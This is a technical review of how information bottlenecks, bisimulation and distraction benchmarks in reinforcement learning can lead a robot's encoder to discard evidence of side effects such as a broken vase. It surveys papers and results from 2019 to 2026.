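An exact bisimulation relation separates two states over any difference in reward, however small or rare. An information bottleneck penalizes the encoder for each unit of information the code keeps about the observation, so a fact stays in the code only if its usefulness outweighs the penalty. The robot's encoder may therefore drop the condition of the vase even when breaking it reduces reward.

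### The price of one fact

Pei and Hou (2019), in *Learning Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective as

$$\max_\phi \;\; \mathbb{E}\big[J(Z)\big] - \beta\, I(X;Z).$$

$X$ is the observation and $Z$ is the code. $J(Z)$ measures how well the agent can act and predict its future reward from the code alone. $\beta$ is the penalty per unit of information, and is unrelated to the $\beta$ that weights a side-effect penalty.

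The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is the average amount by which seeing the code reduces uncertainty about the observation:

$$I(X;Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(z|x)}{P(z)}\right].$$

The fraction compares how likely the code $z$ is for this observation with how likely it is overall. If every observation produces the same codes with the same probabilities, the fraction is always 1 and the mutual information is zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

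Suppose the code already holds the robot's position, and the vase is broken in half of all states, wherever the robot is. An exact record of the vase's condition then adds 0.693 nats. At $\beta = 0.01$ it costs 0.0069, so it improves the objective only if it raises $J$ by more than about 0.007. If the vase is broken in only 1% of states, the record costs less, because the code can nearly always be right by assuming an intact vase:

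$$-0.01\ln 0.01 - 0.99 \ln 0.99 = 0.056 \text{ nats},$$

or 0.00056 at the same $\beta$. But the record is also useful less often. If it helps only when the vase is broken, it must be worth 0.014 on each such occasion in the even case and 0.056 in the 1% case. For a breakage found in one state out of 10,000, the figure is about 0.10. The rarer the damage, the more each instance has to matter to the task before the record is worth keeping.

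In the earlier example, the owner deducts 1 from the robot's reward some steps after the breakage, whatever the robot does in the meantime. Knowing about the shards can't help the robot act, but it does help predict reward, and Pei and Hou's $J$ includes the squared error of that prediction. With a delay of 20 steps and a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted deduction is 0.12. If half the vases are broken, a prediction that ignores the vase is off by 0.06 each time, for a squared error of 0.0037. With a weight of one on that error, this is less than the penalty of 0.0069 for keeping a record of the breakage, so the record isn't worth keeping. With a delay of ten steps, the squared error is 0.030, and the record is worth keeping. Exact bisimulation separates the two rooms in both cases.

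An encoder can also keep a blurred version of a fact, using fewer bits, by making the two codes overlap. It may therefore blur useful facts before it discards them entirely. In the 20-step case, however, no blurred version is useful enough to justify its bits either.

### How training estimates the price

The formula for mutual information contains $P(z)$, the distribution of codes averaged over every observation the agent might meet, which nobody can compute for camera images. The variational bound replaces it with a fixed distribution $U(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian:

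$$I(X;Z) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(z|x)\,\|\,U(z)\big)\Big].$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. For an encoder that outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each entry of the code, the charge per entry is

$$\tfrac12\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\big).$$

An entry whose mean is always 0 and whose standard deviation is always 1 carries no information and adds no penalty. Suppose the encoder uses one entry for the vase, with mean 1 for intact, mean −1 for broken and a standard deviation of 0.5. The penalty is 0.82 nats, although the vase's condition contains at most 0.693 nats of information. Because the penalty is an upper bound on the information carried, training may drop some facts that it would keep if the penalty were exact.

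Timing may also matter, because a code that records the vase early in training could lose it later. When Pei and Hou tracked the estimated mutual information during training on the Atari game Pong, it rose and then fell, and the bottleneck sped up both phases.

### Keeping only what the actions need

Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks*, minimize

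$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] + \sum_t I(x_t;\tilde x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the state and $\tilde x_t$ is the code from which the policy chooses its action. Here $\beta$ multiplies the task cost, so a larger $\beta$ keeps more information. They estimate the mutual information with a second network, which learns to tell matching pairs of states and codes from shuffled ones. After training with several values of $\beta$, they select the policy with the lowest estimated information among those whose average cost stays under a chosen limit.

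That limit can be well above an ordinary policy's cost. In a ball-catching task, Pacelli and Majumdar set it at 24, while an ordinary policy had an average cost of 8.7. The policy they selected had a cost of 18.6 and finished about 18 centimetres from the ball, compared with 9 for the ordinary policy. But it was far less affected by heavy noise in the camera image, which raised its cost to 27 and the ordinary policy's to 188. It also did better in front of six out of seven unfamiliar backgrounds.

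A bottleneck can cause side effects as well as hide them. In another test, a robot starts anywhere on a five-metre track between a wall and a lava pit, and has five steps to reach a spot three metres from the wall. The ordinary policy drove straight there. The task-driven policy drove into the wall from every starting point and then moved right to the goal. After the collision the robot was always in the same place, so the policy no longer needed to read its position from the sensor. With very noisy sensors, the task-driven policy's average cost was 37, compared with 172 for the ordinary policy. Hitting the wall did no damage in the simulator, but in a real room this way of saving information could damage the wall and anything standing against it.

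The bisimulation metric registers a deduction for broken shards even if the robot can no longer avoid it. A task-driven policy's code would omit the shards in that case, because no action depends on knowing about them, but would include them if the robot had to step around them. A robot penalized for breakage therefore has a reason to encode an intact vase in its path, but no reason to encode the broken one afterwards, when calculating a side-effect penalty would require comparing the two. Pacelli and Majumdar's third experiment showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Their policy learned to lift mugs turned by up to 45 degrees either way. When they tested it on mugs at every angle, its failure rate rose from 9.4% to 13.2%, while the ordinary policy's rose from 10.7% to 18.2%. The direction of the handle matters little for lifting the mug, so their policy made little use of it.

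### Charging only for surprises

A standard bottleneck charges for the vase again at every step, even if nothing about it has changed. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, charge only for what the agent could not have predicted. A model $m$ predicts the next code from the present code and action, and the reward becomes

$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \lambda\Big[\ln \phi(z_{t+1}|s_{t+1}) - \ln m(z_{t+1}|z_t,a_t)\Big].$$

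The first logarithm penalizes the agent for reading the next code from the observation, the second reduces that penalty the better the agent predicted the code, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Training adjusts $\lambda$ until the agent stays within a fixed limit on the information it uses.

Predictable control penalizes lasting facts less than a standard bottleneck does. Suppose the agent records whether a vase is broken, and both states are equally likely. Over 100 steps, a standard bottleneck counts 69.3 nats for this record. Predictable control counts about 0.693 nats once, because a broken vase stays broken. With a penalty of 0.01 per nat and no discounting, the record must add about 0.007 reward per step to be worth keeping under a standard bottleneck, but only 0.00007 under predictable control. If the robot breaks the vase itself and the model predicts the breakage, recording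 it adds no penalty. But if breakage never affects reward, any uncertainty about how the vase will break makes it better for the agent to leave the record out.

The information penalty also changes behaviour, since the agent can reduce it by going where its model predicts well. On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, the method achieved a return of 3,562 with 0.3 bits per observation. A bottleneck with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory between steps, reached 1,978, and a standard bottleneck reached about 530. In a driving simulator, policies with a tight information limit overtook fewer cars. When overtaking was impossible, they stayed more than 30 metres behind the car in front, because driving within about 15 metres of it required more information.

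This apparent caution depends on what the task makes the agent watch. In the overtaking task, Eysenbach and colleagues added a penalty of 50 for crashing because their early agents crashed often. By the same logic, the room-crossing robot might walk around the vase if scattered shards would force it to step carefully. It might also shut the dog out of the room if the dog sometimes got in its way. Both choices make the future easier to predict, but shutting out the dog is a side effect.

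Only the policy is limited to the compressed code, while the critic receives the full state. A critic trained on auxiliary goals, as in attainable utility preservation, could therefore detect the vase even if the policy's code omitted it.

### Keeping what two views share

Fan and Li (2022), in *DRIBO*, define irrelevance without using reward. They alter each camera image in two random ways and treat anything the two versions don't share as irrelevant. The loss at each step is

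$$-I\big(S^{(1)}_t;S^{(2)}_t\,|\,S_{t-1},A_{t-1}\big) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{SKL}}\big(p(s^{(1)}_t)\,\|\,p(s^{(2)}_t)\big).$$

The first term rewards the codes of the two versions for sharing information beyond what the previous code and action give. The second term penalizes the difference between the two codes' distributions, measured by KL divergence averaged over both directions. The second term's weight rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 during training on simulated robots. The reinforcement-learning updates also train the encoder, so reward still has some influence on the code.

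For these robots, the two versions are random 84-by-84-pixel crops of a 100-by-100 image. Every crop includes the central 68 by 68 pixels, so a vase in the middle of the picture counts as shared information whether or not the reward depends on it. The vase is therefore more likely to be kept than under a criterion based on the task. For some video games, however, Fan and Li blank out a patch of the image or distort its colours and textures. A small vase under the blank patch, or a crack visible only as a change in colour, would then count as irrelevant.

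Fan and Li trained robots in front of videos of people arranging flowers and tested them in front of other videos. After 880,000 steps, returns were on average 25% higher than the second-best method's. Removing the second term of the loss made results much worse with video backgrounds but hardly changed them with plain ones. Maps of the encoder's activity showed it concentrated on the robot's body.

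The two-view definition doesn't fully explain this success, because both crops usually show much of the same background. Fan and Li partly credit training on sequences, which provides another way to identify whatever changes independently of the agent's actions. Their method did better with 32-step sequences than with shorter ones.

Fan and Li's method did badly on some games in Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. In Plunder, where wooden obstacles block the player's cannonballs, it scored 5.8, compared with 23.3 for the best method. Fan and Li explain that their estimate of mutual information trains the encoder to match two versions of the same moment and tell them apart from other moments. Obstacles that stay in place for the whole game don't help distinguish one moment of that game from another, so the encoder can discard them.

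A vase that has been in pieces since early in the episode is also a static feature. The breakage itself would be easier to keep, because it distinguishes the moments before it from those after. Shards also help to tell episodes apart, and each training batch mixes eight sequences. DRIBO probably has a better chance of encoding the vase than a bottleneck driven by reward alone, but its results on Plunder show that it can miss features that are visible in both versions.

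### Rounding codes and dropping features

Islam, Zang and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Learning in Deep RL via Discrete Information Bottleneck*, add a bottleneck called RepDIB to whatever objective already trains the encoder. In outline, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{host}} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(z|x)\,\|\,U(z)\big) + \text{a rounding loss}.$$

The program splits the code into $G$ groups of numbers and replaces each group with the nearest of $L$ stored vectors, so the final code can take at most $L^G$ values. Eight groups with 16 vectors each would allow about 4.3 billion values, which is more than enough to represent the condition of a vase.

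Whether the representation encodes the vase depends on the host objective. In several experiments the host was an inverse dynamics model given observations several steps apart, which favours information that reveals the agent's action. RepDIB raised the average score on each of four Atari games with an unrelated photograph added to every frame. Breakout improved most, from 19.8 to 41.8.

The researchers also used six hours of video of a real robot arm moving among nine positions, near a television and flashing lights. The rounded code identified the arm's position almost perfectly and removed more of the background than the alternatives did. But the researchers counted only the arm's position as the true state, so a cup knocked over by the arm would not have affected the accuracy score.

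RepDIB can also remove useful information. Islam and colleagues applied it to a system that recognizes human activities from video and wearable sensors. When they rounded the system's combined code, its score fell from 69.35% to 57.47%. When they instead rounded each sensor's code before combining the codes, the score was 69.39%.

If the codes for the intact and broken vases differ only slightly, rounding may map both to the same stored vectors, and a heavier side-effect penalty then no longer helps.

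Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Drop-Bottleneck*, learn a probability $p_i$ of deleting each feature $X_i$ and minimize

$$-I(Z;Y) + \beta \sum_i H(X_i)(1-p_i).$$

$Z$ and $Y$ are the codes of the next and current observations, and $H(X_i)$ is the entropy of a feature, or how much information it contains. The method uses the code to reward an agent for exploring unfamiliar places in a maze. The test adds a television-like patch to the image, and in two of the three versions the agent's own actions change what the patch shows. In one of these two, with a very distant goal, the method earned an average reward of 0.90, compared with 0.37 for a standard variational bottleneck. In this test, ignoring a change the agent caused therefore counts as success.

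Still, this objective distinguishes lasting damage from random pictures, because a broken vase stays broken while a random picture gives no information about the next one. Suppose no other feature reveals the vase's condition. If the vase is broken in half of all states, recording its condition adds up to 0.693 nats to the first term and incurs a penalty of $0.693\beta$. If it is broken in 1% of states, the gain falls to at most 0.056 nats and the penalty to $0.056\beta$, so rarity doesn't change the balance between them. On this idealized calculation, the agent keeps the information whenever $\beta$ is below 1, even if the task never rewards it. However, it would also keep information about slow-moving clouds, and Kim and colleagues estimate mutual information differently.

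### Bottlenecks in robots of 2026

Recent robot policies often learn by imitating demonstrations, so information is useful to them if it helps predict the demonstrated action. *IronMan* (2026) applies a bottleneck to video-model features, which mix visual detail with motion, to isolate what is useful for controlling a robot. Keeping information about shards in such a code helps predict actions only if the demonstrators stopped or walked around them.

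A bottleneck can also remove details needed for the right action. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a small policy that succeeded in 97.0% of trials on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm. When they added the variational penalty to its training loss with $\beta = 4 \times 10^{-8}$, overall success fell to 75.9%. On the ten tasks that share a scene and differ only in the instruction, success fell from 95.8% to 33.0%. In a variant that kept all the image patches, the correct task out of these ten could still be identified from the code 99.9% of the time, but the robot succeeded in only 33.6% of trials. They conclude that the penalty suppressed the visual details needed for each instruction, because it pulls every part of the code towards the same fixed distribution. They trained with a single random seed,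 but the drop is large.

The same policy also benefited from a different kind of limit, a code of fixed capacity. Summarizing each camera view in 48 vectors instead of passing on all 256 raised average success from 83.2% to 97.0%. Freed and colleagues also use a fixed-capacity code in their bisimulation method. Such a limit does not penalize each stored fact, so information about the vase could survive if there is spare capacity. However, the imitation loss does not reward keeping that information unless the demonstrators' actions depended on the vase.

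## What do the distracting-control benchmarks measure, and what do they leave out?

Researchers mostly test robustness to distraction by placing a simulated robot in front of moving scenery and measuring how much reward it earns. The robot can't touch the scenery, so it can't damage it. None of these usual experiments would show whether an encoder has discarded information about the vase. A few recent studies also examine the encoder's representation directly, and their results are more useful for judging what it discards.

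### The Distracting Control Suite

The DeepMind Control Suite, which Zhang and colleagues used to test DBC, normally shows each robot against a single still background. In *The Distracting Control Suite*, Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) point out that every change in such an image reflects a change in something the task depends on, so the suite can't measure how well an agent ignores irrelevant changes. They added distractions to six of its tasks: catching a ball in a cup, swinging up a pole on a cart, running like a cheetah, spinning an object with a finger, reaching for a target with a jointed arm, and walking on two legs.

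Natural videos play behind the robot, running forwards and then backwards so that there is never a sudden cut. To keep the video in view, the designers made the floor partly or wholly transparent in four of the tasks. The colours of all objects, including the robot, shift at random. The camera drifts, rolls and moves closer or further away. Each distraction has its own difficulty scale from 0 to 1 or, for the background, a number of videos:

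| Level | Camera angles | Camera distance (original = 1) | Colour shift per channel | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | up to 9° | 0.95 to 1.15 | up to 0.1 | 4 |
| Medium | up to 18° | 0.9 to 1.3 | up to 0.2 | 8 |
| Top of the scale | up to 90° | 0.5 to 2.5 | up to 1 | 60 |

The distractions change only between episodes in the static version, but also during episodes in the dynamic version. The program alters the scene just before it draws the image and leaves the physics of the task unchanged. An agent is scored only on its return, which can reach 1,000 per episode, averaged over 100 episodes after 500,000 training steps.

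The distractions were very hard for the methods of 2021. The best performer on the dynamic tasks combined random cropping of the images with QT-Opt, an algorithm that learns $Q$ and then searches for the action with the highest estimate. It averaged 820 without distractions, 343 on the easy level and 103 on the medium level. Stone and colleagues also trained agents with the camera turned backwards, so they saw nothing relevant to the task, and the ordinary agents barely beat them on the medium level. Combining distractions lowered scores more than expected from their separate effects. On the easy level, QT-Opt kept 80% of its score with camera changes alone, 97% with colour changes and 87% with videos. Multiplying these gives 68%, but it kept only 42% with all three together.

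According to Stone and colleagues, the agent "cannot affect these distractions". The cheetah and walker tasks are a small exception, because the camera turns to follow the robot, so the robot's movement affects the view. But the random part of the camera's motion does not depend on what the robot does, and neither do the videos or the colours.

### Noise that ignores the agent

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, gave this arrangement a formal definition, the exogenous block MDP. Their example is an agent walking beside a pond in a park. Its camera records its position on the path, but also ducks, ripples and changes in the sunlight. The full state has two parts, an endogenous state $s$ and exogenous noise $\xi$, which evolve separately:

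$$P(s',\xi'\,|\,s,\xi,a) = P(s'\,|\,s,a)\;P(\xi'\,|\,\xi).$$

The action $a$ appears only in the factor for $s$, so the agent can't change the ducks. That factor doesn't include $\xi$, so the ducks can't change the agent's position either. The noise may still follow complicated patterns. "Block" means that each observation comes from only one combination of $s$ and $\xi$, so a perfect encoder could always recover $s$ from the image. In a benchmark with a video background, $\xi$ is the current frame number, which goes up by one at each step whatever the robot does.

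*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) studies a version in which the state is a list of separate variables. It explicitly assumes that exogenous variables evolve independently of the agent's actions and don't influence the reward. Ignoring such variables lets an agent learn from less experience. Suppose a scene contains 20 yes-or-no facts, of which the agent can affect three. There are about a million possible scenes but only eight endogenous states. The amount of experience the paper's algorithm needs depends on the eight states and the logarithm of 20, instead of on the million scenes. Each additional object that the agent could break would add another fact it can affect, which would double the number of endogenous states.

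The vase belongs to $s$ under this definition, because the robot's actions can break it. This suits the purpose of the 2021 paper, which was to train an agent to reach every endogenous state before anyone gives it a reward, so that it can later optimize any reward. Luo and colleagues use the same division but call $s$ the "task-relevant state" and $\xi$ the "task-irrelevant noise". The two pairs of names are equivalent for a robot alone in front of a video, but not for the vase, which the robot can change and the task doesn't need.

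Luo and colleagues say that an encoder denoises perfectly if it gives the same code to observations with the same $s$ and different codes to observations with different $s$. They attribute this property to the all-action bisimulation metric, but their proof covers only observations with the same $s$. If breakage never affects reward, the metric also assigns zero distance to an intact and a broken vase, even though they differ in $s$.

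A *task filter* is an encoder that drops everything that never affects the reward, and a *noise filter* is one that drops only the exogenous part. On the Distracting Control Suite, both remove the video and the colour changes and keep the robot's limbs, so they should earn about the same return. In the room with the vase, however, the task filter merges the intact and broken vases, while the noise filter keeps them apart. A designer therefore can't tell from a high score on the suite which kind of encoder the agent has.

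A low score is also ambiguous, because the return falls both when the representation still encodes much of the background and when it loses information about the robot. Efroni, Misra and colleagues call these failures under-abstraction and over-abstraction, respectively.

An encoder that kept only what the robot moves would do badly on the reaching task, because the reward depends on a target that appears in a random place and that the arm can't move. None of the six tasks includes the opposite case, an object that the robot can change but that doesn't affect the reward.

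### Which pairs the denoising factor compares

Luo and colleagues wanted a direct measure of filtering because earlier studies had mostly inferred it from return. Their denoising factor compares the distances between codes for two kinds of observation pairs. Each pair starts from an anchor, which is an observation the agent encountered under its own policy during evaluation.

- In a *positive* pair, the other observation has the same robot state $s$ but freshly drawn noise. With a video background, the program draws the same robot in the same pose in front of a random frame.
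- In a *negative* pair, the other observation is an independent draw from the situations the same policy visits. The robot's pose usually differs, and so does the noise.

The researchers drew 16 of each for every anchor. If $\text{Pos}$ and $\text{Neg}$ are the average distances between the codes in positive and negative pairs, the denoising factor is

$$\text{DF} = \frac{\text{Neg}-\text{Pos}}{\text{Neg}+\text{Pos}}.$$

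An encoder unaffected by the noise has $\text{Pos} = 0$ and scores 1, provided it still separates some of the negative pairs. An encoder that responds only to the noise scores about 0.

If an experimenter added a vase to one of these tasks and treated its condition as part of $s$, the vase would be in the same condition in both halves of every positive pair, so those pairs wouldn't show whether the code records it. In the negative pairs, the vase would sometimes differ, but so would nearly everything else. For example, if $\text{Pos}$ is 0.2 and $\text{Neg}$ is 1.0, the score is 0.67. Dropping the vase from the code might reduce $\text{Neg}$ to 0.98 and the score to 0.66. With $\text{Pos} = 0$, the task filter and the noise filter would both score 1. If the experimenter instead treated the vase as noise, because the task doesn't need it, the positive pairs would include intact and broken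 vases, and an encoder would score lower for distinguishing them.

We could answer the question about side effects with a third kind of pair, in which the robot, its pose and the background are the same and only the vase differs. The denoising factor never isolates such a pair.

### What the large comparison found

The study tested five methods that learn behavioural distances: DBC, the version of DBC with a limit on code size, and the later methods MICo, RAP and SimSR. The baselines were plain SAC and DeepMDP. Twenty tasks supplied the robot's state as a list of numbers with random numbers added, and 14 supplied camera images. The 370 configurations combined these tasks with different kinds and strengths of noise. In every configuration, the noise evolved independently of the robot's actions.

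SimSR did best on most of the number-based tasks, and RAP did best on most of the image-based ones. But RAP's published settings weight one part of its distance, the angle between codes, at one millionth, which Luo and colleagues say almost disables metric learning. SAC and DeepMDP also performed strongly, although neither learns a metric.

A standard rescaling step called layer normalization often mattered more than the choice of metric. Adding it to DeepMDP's encoder raised the average return on a difficult finger-turning task from 168 to 926. SimSR scored 885 on that task without layer normalization and 917 with it. But SAC's return on a running task fell from 635 to 535 when layer normalization was added. Layer normalization improved DeepMDP's denoising factor substantially, but had only a modest effect in the separate test where an encoder learned from the metric alone.

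Earlier work on bisimulation metrics commonly used grey natural videos as backgrounds, but these were not much harder than a plain background for SAC and DeepMDP. Success against grey videos is therefore rather weak evidence of filtering, and what kind of filter the encoder has learned is a separate question. Colour videos were a harder test when agents were evaluated on videos not used in training. The hardest setting was independent random noise in every background pixel.

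### VIBES and the standings in late 2026

In November 2026, Freed and colleagues reported the highest average so far on the suite's easy dynamic level, with a method called VIBES. It learns a world model, meaning a model that predicts what will follow from the agent's actions, and trains the policy on imagined futures. The best-known method of this kind, Dreamer, trains its code to reconstruct the image. VIBES instead maximizes

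$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \ln\frac{\hat p(z_t\,|\,z_{t-1},a_{t-1})}{\hat p_{\text{adv}}(z_t\,|\,\text{full history})} + \ln \hat p(r_t\,|\,z_t,a_t)\right].$$

The last term favors codes from which the model can predict reward. The fraction compares two predictions of the next code $z_t$. The model in the numerator uses only the previous code and action, while the one in the denominator, called the adversary, uses all past observations, codes and actions. If the adversary predicts better, the previous code is missing information that helps predict the next one, and training pushes the encoder to restore it. With an ideal adversary, the average logarithm of the fraction is at most zero, and it reaches zero when the previous code contains everything in the history that helps predict the next one and the model uses it correctly.

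The adversary doesn't make the encoder represent a vase that has no bearing on reward. Its input is the raw images, which show the shards, but it is trained to predict the next code. If that code contains no information about the vase, the shards don't help with the prediction, so the encoder isn't trained to represent them. If the shards slow the robot down, they do help predict the robot's next position, and training then pushes the encoder to represent them.

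Only the code's fixed capacity pushes the encoder to discard unnecessary information. The code has 50 entries, a mean of fixed length and a fixed amount of random noise. Freed and colleagues prove that the best solutions would be bisimulation relations if a code could capture everything needed for both predictions. They also prove that their own encoder, because of its noise, can only approach this ideal.

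All the agents in the comparison trained for 500,000 steps and were tested on videos not used in training. The table includes two variants of VIBES, and its last two columns give results for the reaching and walking tasks separately. HRSSM combines a bisimulation loss with hiding parts of the image during training, and CoRe learns its code by matching predicted codes to real ones.

| Method | Average of six tasks | Reaching | Walking |
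|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 930 | 574 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 925 | 556 |
| HRSSM | 599 | 598 | 611 |
| CoRe | 586 | 340 | 744 |
| VIBES trained to reconstruct images | 417 | 360 | 639 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 332 | 547 |
| DBC | 68 | 89 | 29 |

VIBES had the highest average on four of the six tasks, but CoRe was significantly better on the walking task. VIBES without its adversary slightly exceeded HRSSM's overall average, so much of the improvement must come from the rest of the design. The lead over HRSSM came mostly from the reaching task. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods mainly represent what the robot's actions influence and so lose information about the target. VIBES has to keep that information because the target determines the reward.

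Results from the reaching task also suggest that VIBES behaves at least partly like a task filter, though the evidence is a set of pictures from one task. Freed and colleagues took 20 codes and found the five nearest neighbours of each from other episodes. The neighbours had different backgrounds and colours but the same arm pose relative to the target. In some, the arm and target had both rotated about the centre of the scene. Such a rotation doesn't change the best actions, so the task doesn't need the arm's absolute direction. A pure noise filter would have kept that direction, because it is part of the endogenous state. Merging these rotated scenes hides nothing the robot has done, since the robot can't rotate the target.

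### Similar returns, different codes

Freed and colleagues also tested VIBES on Realistic ManiSkill, in which a simulated robot arm lifts a cube or turns a tap in front of a real indoor scene. The program picks one of 88 scenes at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed. DreamerV3 had done badly against the moving distractions, but here its average returns were 607 for lifting the cube and 851 for turning the tap, compared with 562 and 757 for VIBES. With six training runs each, neither difference was statistically significant. VIBES had less than a third as many learned parameters as DreamerV3 and used about half as many interactions with the environment.

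The researchers then examined what the two codes contained. For each training run, they encoded 5,000 frames from 50 episodes and found each frame's five nearest neighbours, excluding frames from the same episode. They measured how often a neighbour came from the same indoor scene as the frame. If the encoding did not depend on the scene, the figure would be about 1.1%.

| Neighbours that share the scene | VIBES | DreamerV3 |
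|---|---|---|
| Lifting the cube | 8.0% | 40.9% |
| Turning the tap | 5.6% | 41.0% |

DreamerV3 grouped its experience largely by room, while VIBES grouped it mainly by the positions of the gripper and the object. This difference did not show up in their returns. Two agents can therefore do about equally well at a task even though one records far more irrelevant information, so a designer who wants to know whether an agent could notice a broken vase has to examine its encoding. A similar neighbour count could answer that question if the experimenters varied an object that the arm can knock over. The published test varied only the room, so its results can't show how either encoder treats damage.

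Like DBC's encoder, the VIBES encoder has to be retrained whenever the reward changes, for example when a designer adds a side-effect penalty. Freed and colleagues contrast VIBES with large world models such as DreamerV4, which learn general-purpose representations from unlabelled video but need far more data and parameters.

### Other tests from 2026

Other recent methods use different versions of the tests, so we can't rank their scores alongside those of VIBES. In *TaskSense*, Islam and Huber (2026) kept the camera and colours fixed but replaced the background with a random video frame at every step. Their method extends DreamerV3 by learning to mask parts of the image before encoding it. With these backgrounds, it averaged 490 over six tasks, against 397 for ordinary DreamerV3. On plain backgrounds, it averaged 708 against 777, so the mask may also remove some useful information. On a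 running task with a two-legged robot, TaskSense scored 474 on plain backgrounds and 531 with distractions, which suggests that chance accounts for part of these differences.

TaskSense learns a mask over the image, partly by predicting the robot's actions. On the cheetah task, the mask kept the legs and suppressed the torso. Islam and Huber treat task-relevant and control-relevant information as "interchangeable", which they list as a limitation. The assumption is reasonable on their benchmark, because everything irrelevant to the task there is also beyond the robot's control.

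*StarWM* (2026) separates two explanations for successful filtering. In one test, a background video plays in order, so the model can predict the next frame. In another, the background is unpredictable, so a method can succeed only by using the distraction's location or its lack of response to actions. This helps identify the cues a method relies on, but the agent can't influence the background in either test. *CF-JEPA* (2026) trains a world model without reward and divides the state into controllable and uncontrollable parts. It assumes that all visual distractors are uncontrollable. Such a method is meant to keep whatever the agent can change, whereas VIBES is meant to keep whatever affects reward, but both would do well on a test with a video background by ignoring the video.

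### Distractors that look controllable

Some benchmarks use distractors that resemble the robot or the objects it handles. In *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022), one background video in three shows the same or a similar robot moving behind the one the agent controls. *AD3* (2024) uses a similar test. Because the robots look alike, an encoder must distinguish them by which one responds to the agent's actions or which one's movements earn reward. These tests come closer to measuring what the agent causes, but the agent still can't affect the background robot, which follows a recording.

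Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) go furthest in this direction in *World Models with Configurable Perception*. In Push-T, one of their three environments, a round pusher must push a T-shaped block into position. The researchers cut moving blocks out of recordings of other attempts, recoloured them and pasted up to eight into each image. A short description tells the agent which block is the real one. Their method, ConfigWM, learns to predict the clean image's encoding from the cluttered image and the description. Averaged across the three environments, ConfigWM kept 83.8% of its original success rate with eight distractors, while the other methods kept 42.0%.

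The pasted blocks exist only in the image. The pusher can pass over one without moving it, so ignoring the blocks never hides anything the pusher has done. If the blocks were solid, the pusher could knock one out of place on its way to the target, which would be a side effect. An encoder trained to reproduce the code of the clean image would then learn to leave out the displaced block.

The maze test for Drop-Bottleneck let the agent change a distractor, the television-like patch, but the picture on it had no lasting effect. A version of Push-T with solid extra blocks would be a fairer test for side effects. The experimenters could move one extra block, hold everything else fixed and measure the distance between the representations before and after. They would need to report that distance alongside the success rate, because an agent could finish the task without representing which other blocks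 it had pushed aside.

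## When does invariance hide a consequence the agent caused?

Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, built an environment where a robot can push solid objects aside without changing its reward. They used it to test a method that sorts the contents of an observation by whether the agent's actions can change them and whether they affect reward. Many side effects are changes to things that the agent can alter but that do not affect its reward.

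### Four kinds of information

The paper's example is a person who wakes up and wants as much sunlight in the room as possible. Opening the curtain lets in light and scares away a bird resting nearby. The weather affects how much light comes in, whatever the person does. A jet plane crosses the sky far away.

| | Affects reward | Does not affect reward |
|---|---|---|
| Actions can change it | curtain | bird |
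| Actions cannot change it | weather | plane |

The best plan is to open the curtain, whatever the weather, the plane and the bird are doing. Wang and colleagues therefore count all three as "noise distractors" and say a good model of the task should leave them out. But the person caused the bird's flight. If the curtain knocked a vase off the windowsill, the vase would belong in the same cell of the table as the bird, as long as the shards didn't block the light. That cell also holds many harmless changes, such as footprints on a carpet.

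An agent can ignore the weather here only because the weather adds to the reward without interacting with anything the agent does. A sailor can't control the wind either, but has to take it into account because it changes how the boat responds to steering.

Wang and colleagues also classify methods by which parts of the grid they keep. By their account, an encoder that has to reconstruct the image keeps all four kinds of information, while bisimulation keeps only the curtain and the weather. One version of their own method keeps everything controllable, which means the curtain and the bird, and the other keeps only the curtain.

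### How the method separates them

The version that keeps only the curtain divides its code into three parts. Part $x$ is for what is controllable and reward-relevant, $y$ for what is uncontrollable, and $z$ for what is irrelevant to reward. Each part has its own model of how it changes:

$$p(x_t\,|\,x_{t-1},a), \qquad p(y_t\,|\,y_{t-1}), \qquad p(z_t\,|\,x_t,y_t,z_{t-1},a).$$

The predicted reward is the sum of a term that depends on $x$ and one that depends on $y$. The model of $y$ does not include the action, so nothing the agent does can explain a change in $y$. Part $z$ may respond to anything, but it can influence only its own future and the image. The bird fits in $z$ because the curtain can scare the bird and no reward depends on the bird.

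These rules don't yet force anything out of $x$, since a model that put the whole scene there would satisfy them. The training loss therefore makes $x$ the most expensive place to store information:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \alpha\big(\mathrm{KL}_x + \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}_y + \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}_z\big), \qquad 0 < \kappa \le 1.$$

The first term penalizes errors in reconstructing the image and predicting the reward. Each KL term measures how much information the encoder took from the new image that the corresponding model had not predicted, and $\alpha$ sets the overall weight of these terms. At $\kappa = 0.125$, the value for the desk experiment below, one nat in $x$ adds as much to the loss as eight in $y$ or $z$. The loss is therefore lowest when $x$ holds only what $y$ and $z$ can't. The agent then trains its policy on $x$ alone. "Discarded" here means withheld from the policy, because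 $z$ remains in the model and still helps to reconstruct the image.

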